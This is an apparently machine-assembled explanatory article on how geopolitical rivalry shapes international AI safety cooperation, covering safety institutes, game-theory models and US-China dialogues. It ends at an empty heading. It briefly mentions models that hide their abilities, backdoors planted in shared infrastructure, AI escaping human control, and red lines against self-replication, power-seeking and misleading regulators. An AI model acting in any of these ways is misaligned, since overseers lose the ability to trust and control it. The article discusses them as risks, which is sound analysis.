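# How geopolitical tension affects international cooperation on AI safety

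## Who cooperates on AI safety, and what counts as cooperation

International cooperation on AI safety means that governments, scientists and companies in different countries work together to identify and reduce the dangers of advanced AI systems. It took its present shape in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States each announced a government body to test the newest systems. Since then, officials have signed declarations, compared testing methods and occasionally tested a model together. Meanwhile, the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, have treated each other as strategic rivals, and the United States has had disputes with its allies.

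Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The category has no clear boundary. In late 2024, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, listed the lack of an agreed meaning of "frontier" among the obstacles to joint work. European Union law places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, a threshold that does not rise as models grow.

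### What a safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that tests advanced AI systems and studies their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's AI Safety Institute is now the AI Security Institute. The American institute, housed in the standards agency NIST, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and did most of its work so far under that name. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to a NIST page of the same name.

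AI safety institutes do research, test models and write guidance, though CSIS noted that a single government body rarely does all three. Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-documented case, reports a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. They study, among other things, how much a model helps with a cyberattack, whether its safeguards stop misuse, and whether people could keep control of a system that did not behave as intended. The institute also briefs British and allied governments and gives away its testing software, Inspect, which several other national institutes use.

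Testing matters most before a model is released, when its developer can still change it. Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model at this stage. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the US arrangement, in which developers sign voluntary agreements and often provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers can see what the model is capable of. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

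Britain's institute relies on goodwill too. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that it has no legal power to make a company share a model. Nearly all the companies it depends on are American. Goodwill has still gained it substantial access. When the American developer Anthropic announced its model Mythos in April 2026, it withheld the model from the public for fear that people could use it to find and exploit security flaws. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the British institute was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the announcement.

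Governments thought this work needed partners abroad partly because the harms cross borders. A model from one country can help an attacker in a second country strike a third. Access to models is also uneven. Most of the countries with institutes are middle powers, such as Canada, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, which have real technical or diplomatic weight but do not lead in frontier AI. If the few institutes with access share some of their results, the rest can follow the risks without repeating every test. Adan, Guest and Araujo made that case in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, before the institutes' first joint meeting.

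Common methods also make results comparable and spare companies from having to prove a model safe by a different measure in each jurisdiction. National interest was another motive. CSIS urged Washington to take part partly because European officials were about to write rules that would mostly affect American companies, and a joint forum gave American officials a way to influence those rules.

### Four kinds of cooperation

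Cooperation can mean signing a statement or handing over an unreleased model. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) distinguishes coordination, in which parties acknowledge shared views or pursue common goals separately and in parallel, from collaboration, in which they do the work jointly. To understand the effects of tension, it helps to divide cooperation more finely, by how much each side must trust the other, that is, how much it stands to lose if its partner behaves badly.

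Shared declarations are the least demanding form of cooperation. At the 2024 Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement reaffirming their intent to guide AI towards good uses. A signatory hands nothing over and loses little if another ignores the text. Declarations are therefore weak evidence for or against deeper cooperation, since even governments on bad terms can sign them at little risk.

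Sharing methods requires somewhat more from institutes. They can exchange testing software, agree on which models to test and for what, or settle what counts as an AI incident. Adan and colleagues rated the risk of sharing such things as very low, but Bucknall and colleagues warn that a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure, and that some safety techniques also make models more capable. Elicitation, which means getting the best possible performance out of a model, is a borderline case. Adan and colleagues listed it in 2024 among the things an institute might prefer to keep to itself, yet the institutes' first joint guidance, summarised in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), includes advice on how to do it. Presumably general advice is safe enough to publish while specific techniques are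 not, but nobody has defined the boundary precisely.

Sharing test results or model access is much riskier. A report on a model's skill at cyberattacks can itself help an attacker, and a company may refuse to let an institute test its model if it expects the results to be passed on. Canada's institute has argued for "selective disclosure", in which evaluators explain a test's purpose and method but withhold sensitive material such as data on chemical or biological hazards. Adan and colleagues suggested that methods for testing national security risks might best be shared only among institutes whose governments already share intelligence. The partnership that Britain and Canada renewed in October 2026 fits that advice. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two countries will share information on frontier risks and capabilities, among other things,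 and will explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges.

Binding limits would require each government to give up something it could otherwise do, such as training or releasing a certain kind of model. A government that complies while its rival cheats may end up worse off than with no agreement. None of the forums described below has produced such a limit for frontier models. Arms control agreements have set binding limits on weapons, and they show that inspection can partly replace trust. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew unarmed surveillance aircraft with agreed sensors over one another's territory, and the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft first.

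More ambitious forms of cooperation do not always require more trust. A limit that both sides can verify might require less trust than lending an unreleased model, and Bucknall and colleagues judged verification research to be among the safer subjects for rivals to share. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Although the subject is important, the agreement included no inspections, so it is closer to a declaration than to a binding limit.

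### Where the cooperation takes place

The AI summits, held first at Bletchley Park and then in Seoul, Paris and India, bring together ministers and company leaders. They have produced mostly declarations and voluntary promises.

The institutes have their own group, formed in November 2024 and renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network) in December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The Network works mainly on shared methods.

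The American and Chinese governments have also talked to each other directly about AI, beginning with a dedicated meeting in Geneva in May 2024.

The United Nations runs two bodies open to a far wider membership. Its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence for all member states. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covers the panel's first findings, including the warning that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a two-day meeting of governments, companies, academics and civil society.

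Scientists also meet unofficially, most visibly in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, whose participants issue joint statements. They cannot commit a government to anything, but they can keep meeting when governments have stopped. Bucknall and colleagues found far more cooperation between American and Chinese academics than between the two governments.

### Tension, and three relationships that people run together

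Geopolitical tension is a worsening of political relations between states, seen in sanctions, export controls (legal limits on passing goods, software or knowledge to foreigners), suspended talks or military threats. These are public acts with dates, so they are easier to study than a general sense that relations are bad. Researchers also build indices, for instance by counting newspaper articles about threats of war or by comparing how states vote at the United Nations. The newspaper indices usually measure tension worldwide, so they are of little use for measuring it between two particular countries.

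Counting suspended AI safety talks as a sign of geopolitical tension makes the explanation circular, because the suspension is what needs explaining. American export controls on advanced chips pose a similar problem. They are a sign of rivalry with China, but they are also AI policy, since their stated purpose is to protect an American lead in AI. A clearer test is whether AI officials change what they do after an event outside AI, such as a military crisis or a tariff dispute.

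Tension also takes different forms in different relationships. The United States and China are rivals, and AI is one of the things they are competing over. NIST lists assessing "adversary" systems for backdoors and malign influence among CAISI's tasks, and the centre has assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It didn't need China's cooperation because Z.ai had published the model for anyone to download.

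Friction between the United States and its allies differs from rivalry with China. The allies are not preparing for war with each other and still share intelligence, but the United States controls most of the models the others want to test. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access returned after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The episode is good evidence of how much allies depend on the United States, but it shows almost nothing about how rivalry with China affects cooperation.

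The remaining relationship is with Russia. War and sanctions make it the most tense, but Russia does not lead in frontier AI and has no seat in the Network, so there has been little cooperation on AI safety to lose. Russia matters more for evidence from other fields. Americans and Russians built and ran the International Space Station together, for example, and the fate of such projects after relations collapsed gives some idea of which kinds of cooperation last. Russia also has a voice in any United Nations process that needs wide agreement.

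### Why timing does not settle the cause

If relations between two governments worsen in spring and their joint testing stops in summer, the record on AI gives several reasons to hesitate before blaming the tension.

Cooperation can change because governments change. In 2025 the second Trump administration turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". One of CAISI's tasks is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A new view of regulation at home could account for much of this even if relations with every other country had stayed the same. The United States also stayed in the Network, where NIST (2026) said in February that CAISI would keep advocating for American interests. This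 is more a change in the terms of cooperation than an end to it.

The reason for the 17-day hold on British access is less clear. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. That might reflect sincere worry about powerful new models, declining trust in Britain, or a wish to have American agencies go first. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted the reversal as part of a softer American stance on international AI safety efforts generally. If so, American policy moved away from cooperation and then back toward it, and tension with Britain may have had little to do with either change.

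A dispute over AI may also cause tension between countries whose relations were otherwise fair. Or a jump in what models can do may alarm governments enough to make them both more hostile and more secretive, without either change causing the other. Tension sometimes even prompts cooperation. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation, because it feared an accidental war.

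Comparing cases would give better evidence. A change of policy is the more likely cause if the United States pulls back from allies and rivals alike, whereas tension is more likely if it pulls back only from the country it is in a dispute with. It also helps to know whether officials cited the dispute as their reason at the time, and whether cooperation resumed once the dispute eased. The cases are few and recent, and some of the decisions are secret, so even careful comparison will often leave more than one plausible explanation.

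Three views dominate the debate over how geopolitical tension affects cooperation on AI safety. The first is that rivalry weakens cooperation because each government fears what the other will gain or learn. The second is that rivals can cooperate anyway, at least where the same accident would harm both and the work reveals little sensitive information. The third, which is more a recommendation than a prediction, is that governments should cooperate only with trusted partners because a rival may use what they share against them.

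## The view that rivalry weakens safety cooperation

This view draws on realism, a school of thought in international relations. Realists start from the premise that no authority above states protects them from one another, so each has to look after its own survival. They argue that this holds even if no government is aggressive, because a government cannot be sure what its partner will do in ten years with the strength it gains now.

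Realism best explains why a government might turn down a deal that would benefit it. Cooperation can also break down because of diplomatic disputes, secrecy, legal restrictions and domestic politics. A diplomatic dispute can stop a meeting within days, while legal restrictions may gradually make joint research not worth the effort.

### Relative gains

Relative gains are what a state gains from cooperation compared with what its partner gains. The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued in 1979 that insecure states considering a deal have to ask "Who will gain more?", because a state that gains twice as much as its partner may use the difference to damage or destroy that partner. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) used this argument against more optimistic theorists, who thought international institutions could help states cooperate by making cheating harder.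 Grieco argued that a deal could fail even if nobody cheated, because states are "defensive positionalists" who may not wish to come first but fear that others will overtake them.

Grieco put the idea into a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

U is the overall value of a deal to a state, V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between the two gains. If k were zero, only the state's own gain would matter. Grieco assumed that k is above zero even between allies. It should be lower between long-standing allies with a common enemy, and higher when a state is in relative decline or when gains convert easily into military strength.

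Suppose American and Chinese institutes plan to develop a test for whether a model hides its abilities. The United States would gain 3 and China 5, perhaps because the Chinese researchers have more to learn from their partners. The deal is worth 3 − 2k to the United States, where k is the weight it gives to China's 2-point advantage. If k is 0.5, the deal is worth 2 and the work goes ahead. Then a confrontation at sea persuades American officials that war has become more likely. If k rises to 2, the value drops to −1 and the United States withdraws, even though the test would work just as well and still benefit both countries. The turning point is k = 1.5. In general, when the partner gains more, the limit is V/(W − V), where V is a country's own gain and W is its partner's. If China stood to gain 4 instead of 5, the limit would double to 3, so a more even deal can survive more tension.

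For China the same deal is worth 5 + 2k, so it becomes more attractive as k rises. By this logic, only the side that gains less should reject the deal. But nobody can measure these gains well, and each government may believe that it gains less. American officials may worry about what Chinese engineers learn, while Chinese officials may suspect that safety rules would lock in an American lead.

Safety research can produce such gaps when it also makes models more capable. Bucknall and colleagues say this of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. A leading state may also fear that a rival will benefit from the knowledge and resources it gains through a joint project. This has some precedent in American companies' joint ventures in China, which gave the Chinese technology industry a significant boost. The first head of Microsoft's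 research lab there later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. However, the same lab introduced deep residual networks in 2015, which advanced the whole field, so it is hard to say who gained more.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found that Grieco's formula can contradict his text. The text implies that a state will refuse whenever its partner gains more. But if a state gains 25 and its partner 60, with k at 0.7, the formula gives 0.5, so the state should accept.

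Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco ignored what happens without a deal. A state may join an alliance even if it strongly objects to how much its ally gains, if the alternative is certain destruction. Suppose that without the test, each country would have an AI accident and lose 4. The United States should then stay as long as 3 − 2k is greater than −4, which raises the limit on k from 1.5 to 3.5. How much tension a safety deal can survive therefore depends on how likely and how bad officials think an accident would be, and officials may disagree about both.

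### Issue linkage

Issue linkage means making cooperation on one matter depend on a dispute over another. For example, if the United States approved a large arms sale to Taiwan, which China claims as its territory, China might want to show its anger without risking a fight. Its foreign ministry could cancel the next meeting of a dialogue that the United States values and that China can suspend with little harm to itself. Technical officials who needed that meeting to approve their joint work would then be unable to start. China suspended climate talks in 2022 and nuclear arms control talks in 2024 in response to disputes over Taiwan.

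A government can link AI safety talks to an unrelated dispute and suspend them, even if nothing about AI has changed and the work involves no secrets. Choosing harmless topics may calm fears about relative gains, but it doesn't prevent this linkage. If anything, the more openly Washington says it wants safety talks, the more useful they become to Beijing as leverage.

Linking a negotiation to wider political and economic issues may advance it as well as undermine it, according to *Interests, Power, Knowledge* (Hasenclever, Mayer and Rittberger, 1996), a review of research on how states create common rules. For example, a government might agree to AI talks in return for lower tariffs, but the talks would then be at risk if the tariffs went back up.

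### Securitisation and export controls

Securitisation is the process by which people come to treat an issue as a matter of national security. The standard account is *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde. Someone with authority presents an issue as a threat to survival, and if the audience accepts this, the government can take measures that ordinary politics would not allow, including secrecy.

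In AI, the process might begin with a report that a rival's hackers are using frontier models. Ministers start describing the models as strategic assets. Intelligence agencies join the testing, some of it moves to classified facilities, and the results become classified too. A researcher who used to send test methods to a colleague abroad now needs permission from an agency whose job includes preventing leaks. The exchange stops, although nobody decided to end it.

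Bucknall and colleagues compare AI with nuclear research, where precautions that seemed sufficient at first may no longer have been enough once the security risks became evident. The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument from rivalry, since a government might tighten secrecy around a more dangerous technology even if it worried only about criminals. Concern about the technology's danger would explain the 17-day hold on British testing at least as well as rivalry with China does.

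Export controls turn suspicion between governments into legal duties for researchers. Suppose the US government adds a Chinese university to a restricted list after a dispute. An American researcher planning a joint safety project with that university must now find out whether any part of it needs a licence. The lawyers at the researcher's university gain nothing from the project and would have to deal with any penalty, so they advise against it.

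Even without a new listing, academics who work with colleagues in a rival country may have to assess how others could misuse the research, look into the partner's military links, and check names against sanctions lists and the work against the US Commerce Control List, which covers items such as encryption software. According to Bucknall and colleagues, few of these procedures address the details of a particular technology. Researchers therefore get little help in telling harmless safety projects from risky ones, and they probably forgo more work out of caution than because the law forbids it.

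American export rules generally exempt openly published research, so they should mainly hinder cooperation that involves unpublished methods, direct technical help or model weights, the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves. The damage may last even if relations improve, because a listing stays in force until officials remove it.

### The domestic cost of helping a rival

Politicians also have to defend cooperation at home. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) describes the mood in September 2026, a week before a planned meeting between President Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Trump was claiming that stronger AI regulation could let China overtake the United States, and had repeatedly said that the nation that leads on the technology "wins". The US government had also accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract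 capabilities from American models. An American official who favoured joint testing might decide not to propose it, expecting opponents to attack it on these grounds.

Satisfying both countries at once is difficult. That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wrote that this would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on sales of advanced chips. His support for the chip restrictions may have made cooperation easier to defend in Washington, but it made cooperation harder to defend in Beijing. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times called Amodei's remarks a "Cold War playbook". A Chinese official who then praised the cooperative part of the essay would have risked appearing to accept containment.

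Leaders can make it less politically risky to propose cooperation. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at Johns Hopkins University, told ABC News that Trump and Xi did not need a formal agreement and could "create political space" just by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries. It is hard to know how much cooperation the lack of such space has prevented, because there is no record of proposals that people were afraid to make.

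### Replies from Snidal and Powell

The best-known replies to Grieco concern relative gains. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that relative gains obstruct cooperation between two states but argued that they matter much less when more states are involved. Suppose state A gains 3 from a deal with B, which gains 5, while C and D stay out. A falls 2 behind B but moves 3 ahead of both C and D. If A refuses, B may make the same deal with C, and A will fall behind both of them.

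This reply applies fairly well to the Network of safety institutes, where a member that stayed out because Japan might gain slightly more would fall behind most of the others. It applies poorly to the United States and China, because frontier AI is close to a contest between two countries, and Snidal agreed with the realists about such contests.

Snidal also found that relative gains matter less when the original problem is not a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident is not much of a prisoner's dilemma, since a country would gain little by secretly using a different definition. A promise to limit the training of new models is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma.

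Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, take another point from Snidal, that relative gains should rarely prevent cooperation when the absolute gains are substantial. Grieco's own formula supports this if the gap between the two states' gains stays the same as the gains grow. If a state gains 30 (V) and its partner gains 32 (W), the state should cooperate until k, its sensitivity to the gap, reaches 15. Keohane and Martin also argue that institutions can reassure states by providing information about who gains what. A joint testing programme could provide some of this information by recording which methods each side contributed and received, although it could not record what engineers learned from them.

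Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced states' concern for relative gains to the constraints they face. If war would cost too much, a partner cannot easily use its larger gain as a threat, so the other state has less reason to mind it. The essay *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) concludes from this that a state's degree of concern, k, itself needs explaining. Anyone who attributes a failed deal to a rise in k also has to explain what made the partner's gain look dangerous.

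Powell's argument has some force for the United States and China, because neither could invade the other without risking nuclear retaliation. Keohane and Martin point out that even the realist John Mearsheimer conceded that states may not put relative gains first where secure nuclear forces make aggressive war unlikely.

But AI could help a state do serious harm without an invasion. For example, a state can turn knowledge from cyberattack tests into a threat quite directly. Some people also fear that AI could give one side a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that a rival could no longer defend itself. If it could, nuclear deterrence would be less reassuring and even small early gains might matter. Powell's reply is therefore more convincing for general guidance and shared definitions than for the tests that governments most want to keep secret.

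The fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage can also be a reason to cooperate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on the race to build AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, argues that cooperation could reduce both the dangers of the race and the chance that an opponent gains such an advantage. If so, a deal might give a rival less of an advantage than racing would. The deal would probably need limits that each side can check, because joint safety research alone would not hold a rival back.

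Grieco replied to both critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and that Powell's model, though constructive, left out important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. Relative decline may be one such source that matters for AI. If Chinese models catch up, American officials may become more protective even if the risk of war has not changed. Hasenclever and colleagues similarly describe realists as expecting cooperation to break down more easily when the distribution of power shifts.

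### What the view predicts

None of these theorists wrote about testing AI models, so the predictions below are inferences from how each mechanism works, and the speeds are rough estimates.

| Mechanism | What should fail first | How fast | What could restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative gains | Model access and sensitive test results | Months, as officials review agreements or let them lapse | Less fear of conflict, or a more even deal |
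| Issue linkage | Official talks on any subject | Days or weeks | Progress in the outside dispute |
| Securitisation | Exchange of unpublished results, sometimes with allies too | Months or years | A deliberate decision to relax secrecy |
| Export controls | Joint work on unpublished methods | At once for new projects, months for existing ones | A licence or a change in the rules |
| Domestic cost | Proposals not yet made in public | At once, but out of sight | Public support from leaders |

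Rivals are therefore likely to agree only rarely to binding limits or shared access to unreleased models, and to end these arrangements early if relations worsen. Exchanges of general methods are likely to last longer, and declarations longest. The main exception is issue linkage, in which governments tie cooperation on one issue to disputes over another. It can halt a harmless dialogue between governments while academics in the same countries continue more sensitive work, at least until the law or their universities stop them.

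Between allies, k (a state's sensitivity to its partner gaining more than it does) should be low but above zero. This implies that allies will dispute who sees a model first or who may pass on the results, but will not stop cooperating altogether. The age of an arrangement should also matter. Lieshout argued that states that are already cooperating are more likely to continue through hard times if the arrangement adds a lot to their capabilities. Most AI safety arrangements are only a few years old and have had little time to become that valuable.

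It would count against this view if the United States and China kept exchanging sensitive test results through a military crisis. So would cooperation usually collapsing while relations were calm, because a change of government or policy would then be a more likely cause than rivalry.

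## The view that rivals can cooperate on safety anyway

People who hold this view accept that the United States and China are rivals and will probably remain so. They argue that some AI disasters would hurt both countries and that preventing them would give neither an advantage. They add that enemies have made safety agreements before, in one case within a year of nearly going to war. If they are right, tension should narrow cooperation without ending it.

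### Harms that would reach both countries

The clearest examples of shared risks are an AI system that escapes human control and an engineered pandemic. Either would threaten both the country where it began and its rival. Bucknall and colleagues add crime that neither the United States nor China can manage alone, and note that the two countries have agreed to act together against money laundering through cryptocurrency.

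Other harms are less evenly spread. A gang that uses a model to attack American hospitals does China no direct harm, and a government may tolerate hackers who leave its own country alone. The premise therefore holds for a fairly short list of dangers, not for AI safety as a whole.

Suppose each country would lose 100 in a disaster, and the probability of that disaster is 10% if they work separately but 6% if they work together. Working together reduces each country's expected loss from 10 to 6, a gain of 4. Because both gain the same amount, concern about relative gains doesn't reduce the value of cooperating, however much the countries fear each other.

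That result depends on both countries losing the same amount in the disaster. If China would lose only 50, it would gain 2 from the project and the United States 4, and by Grieco's formula China would refuse once its sensitivity to the gap passed 1. The gains would also be unequal if one side's engineers learned more from the project, so the choice of subject matters. Besides verification research, Bucknall and colleagues favour work on shared protocols.

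### Stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma

Even if both sides would gain equally from cooperating, neither is certain to do it. The political scientist Robert Jervis opened *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) with Rousseau's story of hunters who will all eat well if they trap a stag together. If one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Game theorists call this a stag hunt or assurance game. Each side does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to act in its own interest alone if it expects the other not to. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does.

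*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the race to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work) is a stag hunt. It illustrates this with the following payoffs to one country.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Country races | 2 | 1 |

Holding back is better if the rival holds back (10 against 2), but racing is better if the rival races (1 against 0). Changing the 2 to 12 would turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma, because racing would then be better whatever the rival does.

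With the original numbers, where mutual restraint is worth 10, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. If mutual restraint were worth only 3, that chance would have to be better than even. Tension does harm here by lowering each country's confidence that the other will hold back, even if neither's interests have changed. A crisis that cut this confidence from 60% to 40% would end restraint if the value were 3, but not if it were 10.

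Those payoffs are assumptions, so they cannot show which game the two countries are really in. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive a condition for it. Each of two countries chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one that neglects risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 20, and a careful country has a 30% chance of beating one that rushes, then rushing against a careful rival brings an extra 16 on average, before subtracting the harm from the added danger. Both countries bear that harm if either rushes. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the harm is 10, but if it is 20 they are in a game like the stag hunt, where mutual caution is stable.

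If joint safety research works, it lowers c. A fall from 20 to 12 would make rushing less dangerous, but it would also give each country a reason to rush. The research could offset this if it also made each country more confident that the other would hold back.

Abraham and colleagues also model a repeated game, in which the countries choose between caution and haste in each round until one of them succeeds. Each country can punish the other for rushing by rushing in every later round. This threat can sustain caution even where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that success is likely to be many rounds away and both countries gain more before then from steady development than from mutual haste. Cooperation should therefore get harder as a breakthrough seems closer.

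The gap between competitors also affects whether they cooperate. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a choice between pausing work on superintelligence and racing with a 15% risk of catastrophe. In the model, countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level, since a sprint might decide the winner. When the gap is larger, the leader may pause while the laggard carries on because it has a small chance to overtake. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (October 2026) cited a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year. Under the model, this narrower gap makes a pause harder to arrange unless both governments think a catastrophe would be extremely damaging.

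Roussel and colleagues believe that fear of such a catastrophe is growing. Much of their evidence comes from open letters and opinion polls, which are a poor guide to what the two governments believe.

Most of this theory concerns racing and pausing, but much safety cooperation doesn't require either country to slow down. In the earlier example, a government determined to win would still gain 4 from the joint work. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that part of the stag, the benefit of cooperating, is avoiding mistakes, such as a military escalation that begins because one side overestimates the other. This is a more modest goal than a moratorium and probably easier to achieve.

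### Two treaties between enemies

In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Ten months later they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Radioactive fallout from tests had spread around the world, so the harm was shared. The treaty also required few concessions from either side. Both could keep testing underground, and both could detect most forbidden tests without inspecting the other's territory.

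The 1963 test ban treaty is better evidence that enemies can cooperate after a scare than during one. By that summer relations were improving, and the two governments had just agreed to set up a hotline. Tension had set cooperation back when relations were at their worst. In 1961, during the Berlin crisis, the Soviet Union ended a pause of nearly three years in nuclear testing.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968, while American troops were fighting a Soviet-backed government in Vietnam. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, while the existing nuclear powers kept theirs. The superpowers thus shared an interest in restraining others without changing the balance between themselves. Seven weeks later, Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia. The US Senate delayed its approval until 1969, but the treaty took effect in 1970.

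The closest parallel in AI would be an American and Chinese effort to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and criminals. But anyone can copy a model once a company has published it, a problem the negotiators of 1968 did not face because bomb material is hard to make.

China's history with these treaties is less encouraging. It rejected the test ban, which it saw as a way to preserve the superpowers' monopoly, and tested its first bomb in 1964. It stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. A country that is catching up may reject a safety agreement even if the danger is real.

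### What Americans and Chinese already agree on

Scientists from both Cold War blocs met at the Pugwash conferences, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* credits with influence on both treaties. The extent of that influence is hard to judge, since the governments had their own reasons to sign. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are an attempt at something similar. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang started them in October 2023. Yao and Zhang work in China.

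The first meeting, in England, produced a general call for coordinated action, which CHAI published as *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. The second, in Beijing, produced IDAIS's more specific *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It proposed that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, substantially help people design weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about any of these. Countries would have to meet common standards, checked by an international audit, to sell into global markets. According to FAR AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the scientists then met senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm.

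Participants at a meeting in Venice later in 2024 called AI safety a global public good. In July 2025, leading Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that again called for red lines, and also for research on systems that are safe by design, according to aisafetychina's *Special Edition* newsletter.

The London statement of April 2026 had a different emphasis. Its full text, included in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), warns that people outside government with minimal resources could gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. It says leading AI powers, particularly the United States and China, have a special responsibility to coordinate, and it calls for a legal compact, not just voluntary promises, to require testing before release. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the statement directs attention to a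 danger from third parties, which rivals may find easier to discuss than limits on their own models.

The dialogues show that unofficial contact can continue despite export controls and a tariff war. They are weaker evidence of wider agreement, because people who doubt the dangers of AI are unlikely to attend.

*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) looked for agreement in documents that governments and companies wrote mainly for domestic audiences. The sample, collected in April 2024, contained 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, including regulations, technical standards and company reports. Researchers read them in the original languages and sorted 430 passages by the risk or policy discussed. Two authors independently rated the overlap on each topic as strong, moderate or weak, and settled disagreements through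 discussion.

| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting different groups |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; bias; opaque reasoning; poor performance in unusual conditions | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing; watermarking |
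| Weak | Privacy | Liability; disclosure; risk assessments; limits on data and computing power; pilot schemes |

American and Chinese documents overlapped most on ordinary product quality and only moderately on dangerous capabilities, where the argument that rivals will cooperate to avoid a shared disaster applies best. American documents discussed loss of control much more than Chinese ones did. A Chinese state-linked think tank tested models for help with hazardous chemicals, but it classified this as illegal content, alongside gambling and pornography. One version of a Chinese safety standard mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped the reference.

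Siddiqui and colleagues nevertheless recommended that the two governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep advanced AI from violent groups, and that standards bodies handle reliability. The American half of their comparison is now dated because it relied heavily on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025. They expected some continuity between administrations, mainly in standards-setting, chip controls and a limited willingness to talk to Beijing.

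### When a shared danger is not enough

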